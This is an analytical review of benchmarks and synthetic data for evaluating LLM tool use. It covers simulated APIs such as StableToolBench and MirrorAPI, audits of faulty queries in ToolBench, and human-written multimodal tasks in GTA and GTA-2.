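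One objection to the simulator is that it invents data. It also keeps no lasting record of what a tool has done, so if a model adds a run to a calendar and then lists the day's events, the run may not appear. And because the server hides outages, the score provides little evidence of how a model copes with them.

Some tasks still fail for technical reasons. *CodeTool*'s rules for filtering StableToolBench's test set mention calls that fail because the cache has no entry, and APIs whose parameters don't match their documentation.

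The score also depends on which models simulate the tools and judge the answers. Guo and colleagues tried two versions of GPT-4 Turbo as the simulator, each with two settings for randomness, and the scores of the eight systems varied by 1.3 to 4.1 points. Changing the judge made a bigger difference. In June 2024 the team switched the judge to a later version of GPT-4 Turbo because the earlier one could give unstable evaluations. With search, GPT-4's published score fell from 69.7% to 58.5% and GPT-3.5's from 68.1% to 63.0%. GPT-4 went from 1.6 points ahead to 4.5 points behind, although both sets of scores apparently came from runs made in February 2024.

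Researchers were still reporting solvable pass rates in 2026. Kutschka and Geiger (2026), in *Notation Matters*, compared compact data formats for tool calls on four benchmarks, including StableToolBench. Such a comparison within one paper is fairly safe if the simulator and judge stay the same.

### MirrorAPI: a simulator trained on real responses

In 2024 the team argued that the lasting solution was a trained open model, because OpenAI could change GPT-4 at any time. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built one in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*. They used LLMs to write calls to working RapidAPI services and recorded the responses. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 95,272 pairs of requests and responses from 7,437 APIs. GPT-4o wrote some of the pairs, using real ones as examples.

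MirrorAPI's training data include about 10,000 failed calls with missing or incorrect arguments, so it can learn to reject bad calls. A GPT-4o judge scored responses to failed calls on how well they followed the documentation and the request. For APIs outside its training data, MirrorAPI averaged 8.3 out of 10, while GPT-4o averaged 2.1. However, the team discarded real responses that contradicted the API documentation, so the simulated tools probably follow their documentation more closely than the real ones do.

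MirrorAPI is much better at imitating APIs from its training data than unfamiliar ones. The team measured similarity to the real response with BLEU, which scores the overlap of short word sequences from 0 to 100. For successful calls to APIs from the training data, MirrorAPI scored between 74 and 86, and GPT-4o between 10 and 15. For unfamiliar APIs, MirrorAPI scored 35.6 and GPT-4o 13.4.

In the most informative test, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o write new queries for working APIs and kept 158 for which all the tools responded. They then ran three models on the same queries with real tools, with tools simulated by GPT-4o and with tools simulated by MirrorAPI. Pass rates with MirrorAPI were close to those with real tools, but those with GPT-4o's simulations were significantly lower.

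This weakens the conclusion from the disabling experiment, in which GPT-4 Turbo replaced working tools with almost no effect on the scores. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the simulating models, the queries and perhaps the examples in the prompts were different. But they show that a convincing simulator can still change the scores. Similar averages for MirrorAPI and real tools also don't show whether the models passed the same tasks with both.

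The team trained a further version, MirrorAPI-Cache, for StableToolBench itself, using about 110,000 entries from the benchmark's cache. They describe these entries as real API data, but the 2024 server also cached responses simulated by GPT-4 Turbo. Unless the team removed them, MirrorAPI-Cache was trained partly on simulated responses.

Its scores are far lower than those from the GPT-4 server, as the averages for ToolLLaMA show.

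| Simulator and judge | Chain-of-thought | Search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo for both | 33.9% | 46.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo for both, after a fix to ToolLLaMA's code | 48.2% | 54.6% |
| MirrorAPI-Cache, with GPT-4o as judge | 22.8% | 22.9% |

Since the simulator and the judge changed together, we can't tell from these figures which change caused the drop. The advantage of search also disappears. Guo and colleagues suggest that fewer calls fail with MirrorAPI-Cache, so retrying after a failure helps less. If they are right, methods scored higher on earlier benchmarks for recovering from broken tools, a skill that simulation no longer measures.

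The team also introduced a score called final answer completeness, which a small trained judge model assigns from only the query and the final answer. The judge matched human labels 88.3% of the time on a small sample. But because its input leaves out the tool responses, the score doesn't show whether the model being tested took its answer from them or made it up. Both the judge and the simulator can run on a laboratory's own computers.

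### How accurate can a simulator be?

In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) had LLMs invent the tools as well as simulate them. Their simulator checks a call's arguments, then writes a response that fits a record of the current state, such as which seats on a flight are still free. This addresses the calendar problem described above.

The simulator's reported accuracies are 94% and 97%. The first comes from 200 responses that people checked. The second covers 698 responses, but 498 of them were to calls whose correct response was already in the simulator's input, so it mostly reflects the simulator's ability to find and repeat an answer. In a much larger test that excluded such calls, an LLM judged 86% of the responses correct.

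When a tool is invented, its simulated responses can only be checked for consistency with its description. The team's comparison with the benchmark ACEBench is stronger evidence because ACEBench's tools are ordinary programs, so each call has a true response to match. The simulator matched it on 151 of 161 calls, again 94%. Most mismatches came from details such as whether the program checks a user's login before or after the other arguments.

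With 94% accuracy per call, all the responses in a five-call task will be correct only 73% of the time (0.94⁵), if errors are independent. With 86% accuracy, that falls to 47%. Castellani and colleagues intend their tools for training, where a few wrong responses do less harm. For evaluation, they consider hand-built tools and tools based on real APIs well suited.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTM*, also built a simulator for training and looked at which tools it could not replace. They compared descriptions of the simulated tools in its training data with those of more than 39,000 tools from an MCP marketplace and found an overlap of just over 20%. The marketplace tools with no simulated counterpart were mostly server management tools, services for AI models and connections to platforms such as Slack, Discord and GitHub. They consider platform-specific tools inherently difficult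 to simulate without access to the systems behind them. Because they compared only descriptions, their analysis shows which kinds of tools are missing from the simulator's training data but does not measure how badly it would perform on them.

Their training experiments are more direct evidence. A model trained with a simulated search tool did almost as well on real searches as one trained with the real tool (0.417 against 0.424), and it trained about six times faster. But the simulator was given the correct answers to the training questions, which a live search engine does not have. When the simulator replaced a document retrieval tool unlike any in its own training data, the model's accuracy rose to 0.34 by step 40 and then collapsed. Using the simulator for the first 30 steps and the real tool for the remaining 70 gave 0.41, about the same as using the real tool throughout.

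### Testing failures instead of hiding them

Treviño and colleagues take the opposite approach and create failures on purpose in their benchmark, FAIL-TaLMs. Its 906 tools need no access key and come with automatic tests, so a researcher can check whether a tool is currently working. The 1,749 examples consist of 575 complete tasks, 599 from which the team removed a key detail and 575 from which it removed a necessary tool. In 261 of the last group, a person could easily do the missing tool's job, such as telling a joke. In the other 314, the job was harder, such as simulating a rocket launch.

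The benchmark reports two measures separately. The pass rate is the share of tasks that GPT-4o marks as completed in a majority of five verdicts. Awareness is the share of incomplete tasks for which the model answers "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether it has the information or tools it needs. Unlike in ToolBench, a model cannot raise its pass rate by refusing.

In a second experiment, the models could also ask a person for help during the task. The results for two leading 2024 models were as follows.

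| Tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: passed | Aware | Passed with help | GPT-4o: passed | Aware | Passed with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67% | – | – | 68% | – | – |
| Key detail removed | 31% | 42% | 61% | 36% | 18% | 61% |
| Easily replaced tool removed | 41% | 54% | 43% | 44% | 3% | 45% |
| Hard-to-replace tool removed | 9% | 85% | 7% | 11% | 9% | 10% |

GPT-4o's 3% awareness for easily replaced tools looks worse than it is, because the prompt told the models to answer "yes" if their own knowledge was enough, and a language model can tell a joke without a joke tool. The results for hard-to-replace tools are more worrying, since GPT-4o answered "yes" on 91% of those tasks but passed only 11%. Claude recognised the problem far more often but passed about as few tasks, as expected when the necessary tool is missing.

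Being able to ask a person nearly doubled Claude's pass rate on tasks with a missing detail and brought both Claude and GPT-4o close to their scores on complete tasks. It made little difference when a tool was missing, even if the person could have done the tool's job. The models rarely asked in those cases. Claude asked on 19% of the tasks where the missing tool was easy to replace, and GPT-4o on 15%.

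The pass rates for tasks with a missing detail are less certain. For "How is the stock performance today?", a model may assume the user means the S&P 500, and the judge may accept that. Nobody can say whether the user wanted that, because the query is an edited version of one GPT-4o wrote. The team compared the judge with human graders on 95 examples and found 83.2% agreement, but all of these were complete tasks. The awareness figures come from asking models a direct question, and a model that answers it correctly might not notice the problem unprompted.

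FAIL-TaLMs also differs from a typical outage, because it removes the missing tools from the list the model receives, whereas in a real outage the tool is still listed but returns an error or no response. The disabling experiment without the virtual server comes closer, because the model calls a listed tool, gets a failure message and has to decide what to do next. A benchmark could simulate most of its tools and make chosen ones fail at known points. Guo and colleagues suggest that a change to MirrorAPI's prompt could produce such failures, but they have not tested this.

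## Errors in LLM-written queries and how they are measured

A benchmark whose tools work, whether live or simulated, can still give misleading scores if its queries are faulty. *Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) measured how often queries are faulty in ToolBench and in ToolAlpaca, a smaller dataset. ChatGPT wrote the queries for both datasets and also rewrote ToolAlpaca's API documentation.

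### Six criteria

A training instance in these datasets consists of a query and the tool calls that should answer it. Iskander and colleagues judge the query by its specificity, coherence and solvability.

A query is specific if it contains every detail the model needs. One ToolBench query asks about the career of "a famous actor" without naming the actor. A query is coherent if its requests are logically related and come in an order that makes sense in real use. In one incoherent query, a basketball fan asks for details of all NBA players and then a random Chuck Norris joke. A query is solvable if the supplied tools can do what it asks. In one unsolvable query, the user wants to create a temporary email address, but the tools can only list domains and fetch a message by its ID.

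The other three criteria apply to the calls. Parameter alignment requires each argument to appear in the query or follow from it, so a call fails if the user mentions only "a specific location" and the argument is San Francisco. Sufficiency requires the calls to cover everything the user asked for, and minimality rules out unnecessary calls.

These faults affect a score in different ways. The scorer may well judge an incoherent task correctly, since a model can fetch both the NBA data and the joke, but success on such a task is little evidence of how the model handles requests that people make. A missing detail matters mainly when the model can't ask for it, but an unsolvable task can't be completed in any format.

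### Hand labels and an automatic checker

The team hand-labelled 50 instances from each training set and used these labels to test an automatic checker based on GPT-3.5. They then ran the checker on about 125,000 instances from ToolBench and 4,200 from ToolAlpaca.

When asked directly whether a query was specific, GPT-3.5 caught only 36% of the queries that lacked details. It caught 84% when the team instead had it extract the value of each required parameter from the query and mark any that were missing. A query counted as unspecific if at least one value was missing. For coherence, GPT-3.5 judged whether each sentence of the query followed logically from the one before.

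The hand labels are uncertain too. Iskander and colleagues did the labelling themselves and compared their judgments on 20 ToolBench instances using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for specificity, 0.51 for coherence and 0.41 for solvability. People have to judge solvability from API documentation, which is often unclear in ToolBench, so even the label that looks most factual is open to disagreement.

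### How many instances are faulty?

The table shows the checker's results for the training sets and the results of a separate review of ToolBench's test set by people.

| Fault | ToolBench training set, checker | ToolAlpaca training set, checker | ToolBench test set, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query not specific | 20.4% | 17.5% | 27.6% |
| Query not coherent | 22.1% | 4.1% | 21.5% |
| Query not solvable | 18.2% | 12.7% | 32.7% |
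| Any fault in the query | 47.3% | 27.2% | – |
| Arguments not aligned | 47.9% | 33.1% | – |
| Calls not sufficient | 33.6% | 13.6% | – |
| Calls not minimal | 45.1% | 15.9% | – |
| Any fault in the calls | 74.4% | 35.5% | – |
| Any fault at all | 84.0% | 44.8% | – |

The checker also makes mistakes, and the hand labels allow a rough correction. For ToolBench instances as a whole, its precision (the share of flagged instances that really were faulty) was 0.89, and its recall (the share of faulty instances that it flagged) was 0.95. The corrected rate is therefore

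0.84 × 0.89 / 0.95 ≈ 0.79.

The same calculation for ToolAlpaca gives 0.448 × 0.74 / 0.90, or about 37%.

Both figures are rough because each depends on 50 labelled instances. The published accuracy, precision and recall for ToolBench imply that people found faults in 41 to 44 of its 50. At most nine were sound, and the checker wrongly flagged five of those, so it was poor at recognising sound instances. But the human labels also put the share of faulty instances above 80%.

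The checker flagged 47.3% of queries in the training set, and this figure for queries alone is harder to correct. The published rates imply that, in the 50 labelled instances, the checker flagged 39 queries (78%) and people found faults in 31 (62%). The checker would be very unlikely to flag such a high share of a random sample from the training set. Either the 50 instances were not typical or the checker worked differently on the full set, and in both cases its precision and recall on the sample are a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest.

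The 84% also doesn't mean that 84% of ToolBench's test tasks are faulty. Most of the flagged instances have faulty calls, and the test set contains only queries, with no reference calls. Faulty calls do harm when a model is trained on them, and when a benchmark uses them as ground truth, because it could then mark a model's correct call as wrong.

The human review is better evidence about the test set. Five people read 674 of its 1,100 queries. They discarded 37.7% as too faulty to repair and kept the other 420, some of which they rewrote. The share of queries with at least one fault must therefore be above 37.7%. It can't be more than 81.8%, the sum of the three rates, and is probably well below that because many queries have several faults.

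These results fit the earlier clean-ups fairly well. Guo and colleagues used a three-model vote to remove 30% of the test queries as unsolvable, close to the 32.7% here. Du and colleagues removed 43% in a manual review that covered more kinds of fault.

Repairing a query can introduce new problems. In one original query, a user planning a family movie night asks for classic films, a playlist of soundtracks and the latest versions of three programming languages for a cousin. In the repaired version, the user is learning to program and wants videos about C++, an MP3 of a video at a given YouTube address and the latest versions of the same three languages. The repaired query is specific and more coherent, but the address appears to be made up, and Du and colleagues removed queries for that reason. Iskander and colleagues define solvability by the capabilities described in a tool's documentation,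 so a query can count as solvable even if a real call with its inputs would fail.

### What filtering does for a trained model

To find out whether the faults matter, the team trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, on different subsets of ToolBench's training set and tested each version on the 420 cleaned queries.

| Training data | Instances | Pass rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 10,000 | 35% | 31–39% |
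| Sound queries | 10,000 | 49% | 44–53% |
| Sound queries and calls | 10,000 | 52% | 47–56% |
| Sound queries and calls, and useful as examples | 10,000 | 54% | 49–58% |
| Full set used for the original model | 73,000 | 45% | 40–49% |

For the "useful as examples" filter, the team put each instance into a prompt as the only example and measured how well the untrained model then handled seven hand-written queries. Instances that helped more got a higher score.

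Filtering raised the pass rate by up to 19 points when the amount of data was held constant. The filtered selections also did better than the full set, about seven times their size. Most of the gain came from removing faulty queries, even though the checker found more faults in the calls.

However, the same version of GPT-3.5 chose the training data and judged the test runs. If it tended to rate one kind of answer higher, the filtered data would contain more of those answers, and the trained model would score higher for imitating them. On ToolAlpaca, which had only 100 test queries, the model trained on the best filtered selection of 2,000 instances scored 55%, and the model trained on the full set scored 56%, so filtering reduced the amount of training data without improving the result.

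### Choosing the tools before the need

The faults are largely what one would expect when a model has to invent a user for a few sampled APIs, as ChatGPT did for ToolBench. If the APIs have little in common, the easiest solution is to write one request for each and join them with "Additionally", so a basketball fan also asks for a Chuck Norris joke. If an API requires an ID that the model doesn't have, the model can make one up or write "a specific template I have in mind" instead. If the model misinterprets the documentation, it writes a request that the API can't fulfil.

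The comparison with ToolAlpaca supports this explanation. Its queries need at most two related tools, and the checker found 4.1% of them incoherent, compared with 22.1% in ToolBench. But the datasets also differ in documentation quality, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the choice of tools.

In *FinToolSyn*, a project on financial tools, Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) criticise the same order of work for a different fault, which they call "artificial explicitness". A model that has just read the definition of a tool called get_price, which takes the parameter ticker, tends to write "Tell me the price of Apple (AAPL)." The tested model then only has to copy the ticker into the call. An investor who has read that Warren Buffett is selling shares might instead ask whether their own portfolio is safe. That question mentions no tool, ticker or price, so the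 model has to work out what to look up.

Huang and colleagues therefore start from users' needs. They collected 4,000 questions from a large question-and-answer platform and had a language model infer what sort of person might have asked each one. The model used these profiles and pieces of financial news to write new questions, then invented tools that could answer them. As the dialogues were generated, another model compared the queries with real ones to filter out those that were too explicit. This process is closer to how requests arise, but a language model still wrote the final queries, and the tools exist only as descriptions with simulated responses.

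Their benchmark of 843 human-checked examples also includes queries that leave out a detail the model needs. When prompted to write tool calls as text, GPT-4o scored 75% on tasks that needed a single call and 29% on those where it should have asked for the missing detail. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the scores are out of date, but a benchmark made up only of complete queries would not have revealed this gap.

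Iskander and colleagues count a missing detail as an error, while Huang and colleagues object to queries in which nothing is missing. They can both be right because they have different test formats in mind. In a single-query test, the query has to name the actor for the test to be fair, but including the name makes the query less like what many people would type. Filtering for specificity therefore makes such a test fairer but somewhat less realistic. The only way to avoid this trade-off is to let the model ask questions.

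### Running the tools before writing the query

Other builders still start with the tools but run them before writing anything. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to create 5,144 tasks from real MCP servers.

They began with about 3,000 servers, of which roughly 900 offered at least one tool, and kept 240 servers with 993 tools in total. A language model then judged which tools could use another's output as input, producing a map of about 83,000 possible links. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used this map to call the live tools in sequence and recorded every response. It then picked some of the recorded calls and wrote a task that those calls would answer. In an early trial without the map, successive calls were unrelated, and nearly all the resulting tasks needed only a single lookup.

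In one finished task, the user asks whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and by how many years. The model had already looked up both domains, so the expected answer (amazon.com, by three years) comes from actual responses. Lu and colleagues argue that this guarantees that the task can be solved and that the expected answer is correct.

Firefly's audit shows that the guarantee is weaker in practice. People reviewed 50 tasks that had passed an automatic quality check and 50 that had failed it, without knowing which were which. They checked whether the task was clear, whether it had only one defensible answer and whether the tool outputs supported every part of the recorded answer. Of the accepted tasks, 80% met the last condition and 78% met all three. Of the rejected tasks, 38% met all three. If the accepted tasks' 22% error rate also applies to the 200 tasks in Firefly's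 test set, about 44 of them are flawed.

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44.5% of the test tasks on average, and 57% at least once in 16 attempts. Some of the 43% it never solved may be flawed rather than hard. The test also replaces the live servers with a simulator that replays recorded responses. When the team evaluated its own small model, the simulator returned an error for about 35% of calls because they differed too much from anything recorded. Most of these calls were probably wrong, but the simulator could also block a model that found a different valid way to solve the task.

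*Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* describes a similar pipeline for finance, research management, supply chains and music. It fills abstract workflows such as "match, retrieve, analyse" with compatible tools, runs them, and discards any sequence in which a call fails. A language model then writes three queries for each successful sequence, one that states the details and two that leave more to be inferred. This partly addresses the objection about explicitness.

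Of 3,203 sequences, 2,587 (80.8%) were valid. The paper compares this with 15% for the pipeline used to build a large training set in *TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025). In that pipeline, five language models write tasks from the descriptions of tools on 495 working MCP servers. One of the five also rates the tasks for qualities such as clarity and realism. Models attempt the tasks with the real tools only after this rating. It's plausible that many such tasks fail, since nobody has tried the calls in advance.

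But the gap between 80.8% and 15% is difficult to interpret. The execution-first paper doesn't explain how it arrived at the 15%. Its own 80.8% refers to call sequences that passed validation before any query was written, so it doesn't measure how many finished queries match their calls. A query writer can still leave out a necessary detail or describe the wrong goal, as the audit of Firefly's tasks suggests.

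Running the tools first prevents queries that no tool can fulfill, such as a request to create an email address when no tool can do so, because every task starts from calls that worked at least once. But it provides no evidence that anyone would ask the question. Lu and colleagues had a language model rate realism, with an average of 7.8 out of 10, and their human reviewers gave the accepted tasks 4.5 out of 5. The rejected tasks scored 4.28, so the quality check did little to select realistic ones. A reviewer can tell that a question about domain registrations is believable, but not how often people ask it or whether they would phrase it that way. Benchmarks such as *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* start instead with how users behave.

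The method also limits which tasks Firefly can include. To get repeatable results, Lu and colleagues excluded every server that requires a login or keeps information between calls. The request to put a Saturday run in a calendar could not appear, because it needs access to the user's account and changes what is stored there. The same restrictions exclude email, bookings and most office software.

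*LOGIGEN* (2026) also objects that if builders write queries only from successful sequences of calls, the dataset will contain few cases in which a rule blocks the request, for example because a customer has reached a limit or needs approval. A customer who asks for a refund that company policy forbids should get a refusal or an alternative. A pipeline that discards failed calls tends to leave out such requests, although a company would very much want to know how a model responds to them.

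### Comparing synthetic data with real data

Iskander and colleagues apply their six criteria to one instance at a time, so a dataset could pass all six on every instance and still consist entirely of weather requests. In *SynAE*, Wang and colleagues compare whole datasets using three groups of measures.

Their "validity" is the share of instances in which the calls or the final output accomplish the task in the query, which a language model usually judges. This is narrower than the validity of a score. Fidelity is the similarity between the synthetic data and a real dataset, including the wording of the queries, the mix of tools and the order of the calls. Diversity is the variety within the synthetic data. One measure of diversity, the Vendi score, can be read as the effective number of different items, so 100 identical queries score 1 and 100 queries with nothing in common score 100.

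Two of the fidelity measures concern what matters most to someone choosing a model, which is whether the synthetic test leads to the same conclusions as the real one. Both require running several models on both datasets. The task difficulty difference is the average gap in success rate,

TDD = (1/h) × Σ |sⱼ − s′ⱼ|,

where h is the number of models, and sⱼ and s′ⱼ are the success rates of model j on the real and the synthetic tasks. If one model scores 60% on the real tasks and 70% on the synthetic ones, and another scores 50% and 55%, the TDD is 7.5 points. The "ranking divergence" measures whether the models come out in the same order. Despite its name, it is a rank correlation (Spearman's), so 1 means identical rankings and higher is better.

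Wang and colleagues tested the framework by damaging data in known ways. Their main example was 225 conversations about tourist attractions from the T1 benchmark. In one experiment, they masked a share of the text and had a language model fill in the blanks. As the masked share rose from 10% to 90%, the conversations' Vendi score, a measure of diversity, increased from 10.8 to 25.0. The fraction of final outputs that resembled real ones fell from 64% to 24%, so someone who measured only diversity would have wrongly concluded that the data were improving.

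A synthetic test can be about as hard as the real one, or rank models identically, without containing similar tasks. When the synthetic dataset was a single conversation copied 225 times, the three test models still came out in the right order, with a ranking score of 1.0. A language model wrote the synthetic dataset closest in difficulty to the real one, 3.3 points apart, without seeing any real examples, and only 4% of its outputs resembled real ones.

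The ranking score is particularly weak evidence here because the team ranked only three models, all small and of different sizes (1, 4 and 8 billion parameters). With three models and no ties, the correlation can take only four values: 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. A company choosing between several models of similar strength needs a much finer comparison.

The framework is more convincing as a tool for diagnosing problems in a dataset. In a case study, Wang and colleagues removed most conversations about certain types of attraction from T1, lowering its diversity score from 0.72 to 0.48. They first tried to fix this by swapping keywords, such as changing "art" to "sporting" in a user's request. Diversity rose to 0.65, but validity fell from 1.0 to 0.82 because the assistant in the edited conversation might still ask about museums. Having GPT-4o-mini write new conversations worked better, with diversity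 of 0.70, validity of 0.99 and fidelity of 0.94. The validity figures depend on a small judge model, whose agreement with human labels on 100 samples was substantial but far from perfect (a kappa of 0.61).

A larger limitation is that Wang and colleagues used existing benchmarks as their "real" data: T1, multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and planning questions from ACPBench. High fidelity in these experiments means that the synthetic data resemble a benchmark. If that benchmark's queries are unlike what users ask, the synthetic data will be too.

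Where privacy is the obstacle, a company could instead compare its synthetic queries with its own records internally and share only the synthetic ones. A company that has not launched its product has no such records, so it can measure the validity and diversity of its synthetic queries but not their fidelity to its users.

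## GTA: human-written queries for tools that run

Benchmark builders can have people write the queries and run the tools before accepting a task, rather than filter queries that a language model wrote. In *GTA* (General Tool Agents), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this for 229 tasks, each with one or two images.

The GTA team objected to four features of earlier benchmarks: AI-generated queries, "dummy tools" that never run, single-step tasks, and text-only input. Not all of these apply to ToolBench, whose queries needed several APIs and whose calls went to live services while those services lasted. But ToolBench's queries were AI-generated, and such queries tend to spell out the steps, which leaves the tested model little to plan.

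### From fifteen examples to 229 tasks

Experts first wrote 15 example queries with different combinations of tools. Annotators then took each example, kept the same or nearly the same tools, and thought up a new situation. One example shows beers on a table and a menu, and the user wants to know what to pay. Annotators turned this into a task with a photo of eggs and a recipe, in which a user cooking twelve servings asks, "How many boxes of eggs will I need in total?" Both need tools that count objects, read text and calculate. The writers were researchers and student annotators, who earned about $40 a day.

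So the annotators also started from the tools, as ChatGPT did for ToolBench. Their queries are better because the experts chose tools that belong together, and because a person notices when a request makes no sense.

GTA has 14 tools. Six extract information from images, such as by reading text or counting objects, and four create or alter images. The rest are a calculator, an equation solver, a chart plotter and Google search. Anyone who runs the benchmark installs the tools on their own server. Only two, Google search and the reader for mathematical formulas, need keys for outside services, according to the setup instructions in OpenCompass' *GTA*, the benchmark's code repository. Outages are therefore much less of a problem than in ToolBench. Annotators tied search questions to a year or a named source, such as a university's place in the 2024 edition of a ranking, so that the answers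 would stay correct when search results changed.

Three annotators with computer science backgrounds then worked through every task by hand. They called the installed tools in the planned order and recorded each tool, its arguments, its response and the final answer. This record, called the "executable tool chain", serves as ground truth. If a tool misread an image, the team dropped the query. Every remaining task has therefore been solved at least once with the installed tools, whereas reviewers found about a third of ToolBench's test queries unsolvable.

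Dropping these queries also makes the test easier than real use, where a user may have a crumpled receipt that the text reader can't read. GTA measures how well a model uses tools that work, so users would see more failures than its scores suggest.

### Leaving the steps out of the query

Wang and colleagues call a query "tool-implicit" if it doesn't point to a tool and "step-implicit" if it doesn't list the steps. They ruled out "please describe the image for me" because it reveals the image description tool. The egg query doesn't mention counting or reading, so the model has to work out that it needs the number of eggs in a box and the number per serving, then multiply and divide.

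GTA contrasts its queries with one from m&m's, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with images. In that query, the user asks for an illustration for a children's book, then says, "After we have the image, we also need to identify all the objects", and finally asks for the objects to be labelled. A model can follow this sentence by sentence, calling an image generator, an object detector and a labelling tool.

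GTA's implicit queries still give the model all the information it needs. In the egg task, the photo and the recipe contain everything required, so the model never needs to ask the user anything. The team analysed 62 of GPT-4's errors and found that the model had asked for more information in 24 of them. It counted these as failures because the query and images were sufficient. GTA therefore doesn't test whether a model asks when a detail is missing.

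### How the 2024 scores came about

GTA tested 16 models in two modes. In step-by-step mode, the model receives the first few steps of the recorded solution and predicts the next one, without running any tool. In end-to-end mode, it calls the tools itself and has to reach an answer.

The main score, answer accuracy, comes from the second mode and covers 172 tasks. For the 156 with a single correct answer, the model's reply must contain certain phrases and avoid others. For the 16 open questions, three people wrote reference answers, and the model's reply is scored from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the closest one. The other 57 tasks ask for an image and don't count toward the main score. A secondary score includes them, but it checks the arguments the model passed to the image tool, not the image itself.

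GPT-4 had the highest answer accuracy, 46.6%, followed by GPT-4o with 41.5%. None of the other 14 models reached 25%. GPT-3.5 scored 23.6%, and the best open model, Qwen1.5-72B, scored 13.3%. All of these models are long out of date.

Some of the low scores came more from formatting than from planning. Almost all of the 260 errors that the team analysed for Llama 3 8B were format errors, such as tool arguments written in invalid JSON. But better formatting alone didn't solve the tasks. A version of Llama 2 7B trained on the required format completed 72% of steps without an error, up from 31%, but its answer accuracy rose only from 4.0% to 6.5%.

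The step-by-step scores may also be too strict. They marked GPT-4's arguments correct in only 37.9% of steps, yet it answered 46.6% of the questions correctly, even though most tasks need at least two calls. Many of the arguments marked wrong would probably have worked. Answer accuracy avoids this problem because any route to the right answer counts.

### Later scores on the same tasks

Researchers have continued to use GTA, but with different agents and sometimes different tools.

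| Published | Model | Set-up | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GPT-4 | Original | 46.6% |
| July 2024 | GPT-4o | Original | 41.5% |
| March 2026 | GPT-4o | Code-writing agent | 57.1% |
| March 2026 | GPT-4.1 | Code-writing agent | 58.4% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5 | Code-writing agent | 60.9% |
| March 2026 | TraceR1 (8 billion parameters) | Code-writing agent | 56.7% |
| September 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B | Original, 112 tasks | 40.2% |

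The March scores come from *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* (2026), which introduced TraceR1, a small model trained to plan several steps ahead. The September score comes from *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026).

GPT-4o scores 15.6 points higher in the second set-up than in the first. Within the second set-up, GPT-5 leads GPT-4o by only 3.8 points. Changing the set-up apparently affected the score about four times as much as changing the model.

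There are several possible reasons. In the newer set-up, the model calls the tools by writing code, and a separate score measures how often that code runs. *Multi-modal Agent Tuning* (2024), an earlier paper that used the same measures, tested its agent and a baseline on GTA with the agent's own tools. OpenAI may also have updated GPT-4o between the tests. *Anticipatory Planning* took most of its comparison scores from other reports, so test conditions may differ even among the March rows.

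*ReGRPO* (Zhang and Shou, 2026) avoids most of these differences by using the same underlying model and tools as two earlier systems. It uses GTA to test a way of training agents to recover from failed tool calls.

### GTA-2: from single answers to finished work

In April 2026, a team with the same lead author extended the benchmark. *GTA-2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original tasks under the name GTA-Atomic and adds GTA-Workflow, in which an agent has to deliver a finished piece of work in a field such as data analysis, teaching, planning, design or marketing. According to OpenCompass, the team collected the workflow tasks from two main sources and rewrote them, with people involved in the process. The tasks therefore began as somebody's work outside the benchmark but no longer have their original wording.

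A marketing plan can't be checked against a single correct answer, so Wang and colleagues divide each objective into sub-goals, called checkpoints, and divide those again until each one can be verified. For a sales report, the checkpoints might be correct totals, a chart and a recommendation that fits the figures. The chart might in turn need the right months and labels.

The best models completed only 14.39% of the workflows. Leading models scored below 50% on the atomic tasks, lower than GPT-5's 60.9% in the March table. The gap is another sign that scores depend heavily on the set-up. Developers have released stronger models since April, so the 14.39% applies only to models available that spring.

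A model with a low success rate may still do useful work. If a workflow had to meet ten independent checkpoints, a model that met each one 82% of the time would complete only 14% of workflows (0.82¹⁰). If the only error were a wrong total in a report, the user might fix it in a minute, or might send the report to a customer without noticing it. To judge how useful the models are, a company would want to see the checkpoint results as well as the success rate.

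The team also found that feedback based on the checkpoints improved performance. This suggests models can repair some of their work once they know what is wrong. But real users rarely have a list of checkpoints, so they should not expect the improved results.

### The framework around the model

The agent framework, or "harness", is the program that runs the model's tool calls and controls how much of the earlier work the model sees. It may also have the model write a plan, check its output or retry a failed step. OpenCompass' example configuration for a small Qwen model uses a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls that ends after ten turns. No model can finish a workflow that needs fifteen turns under that limit.

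Wang and colleagues report that advanced frameworks such as Manus and OpenClaw completed substantially more of the workflows, and they conclude that the framework's design matters as well as the model's ability.

The conclusion is plausible, and GPT-4o's two scores on the original tasks support it. But a comparison with a finished product can't separate the framework's effect from that of the product's other parts. When a system can't run inside GTA-2's own software, evaluators score only its final output, and the system may use different tools or a different model. The result is still useful to a company that intends to buy the whole product, but much less useful to one choosing a model for its own framework.

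### Human-written and user-sent queries

The GTA paper lists "real user queries" as its first feature and defines them as human-written queries with real-world objectives. People wrote these queries for the benchmark, not because they needed an answer from an assistant. OpenCompass describes the same tasks more accurately as "manually constructed for controlled evaluation".

*A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless calls GTA "grounded in user queries". It also says GTA's tools range from image generation to analytics dashboards, but none of the 14 tools is a dashboard.

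It is easy to imagine a user asking some of the queries. In one, a family of five all take fish oil and want to know how long the bottle in the photo will last. In an odder one, the user shows a picture of a cow and asks how much milk it could produce in 725 days according to Midwest Dairy, a dairy organisation. The rules for annotators explain most of the oddity. The task had to require a web search, so the query names a source. It also had to have one fixed answer and take more than two steps, so the query gives an exact number of days to multiply by.

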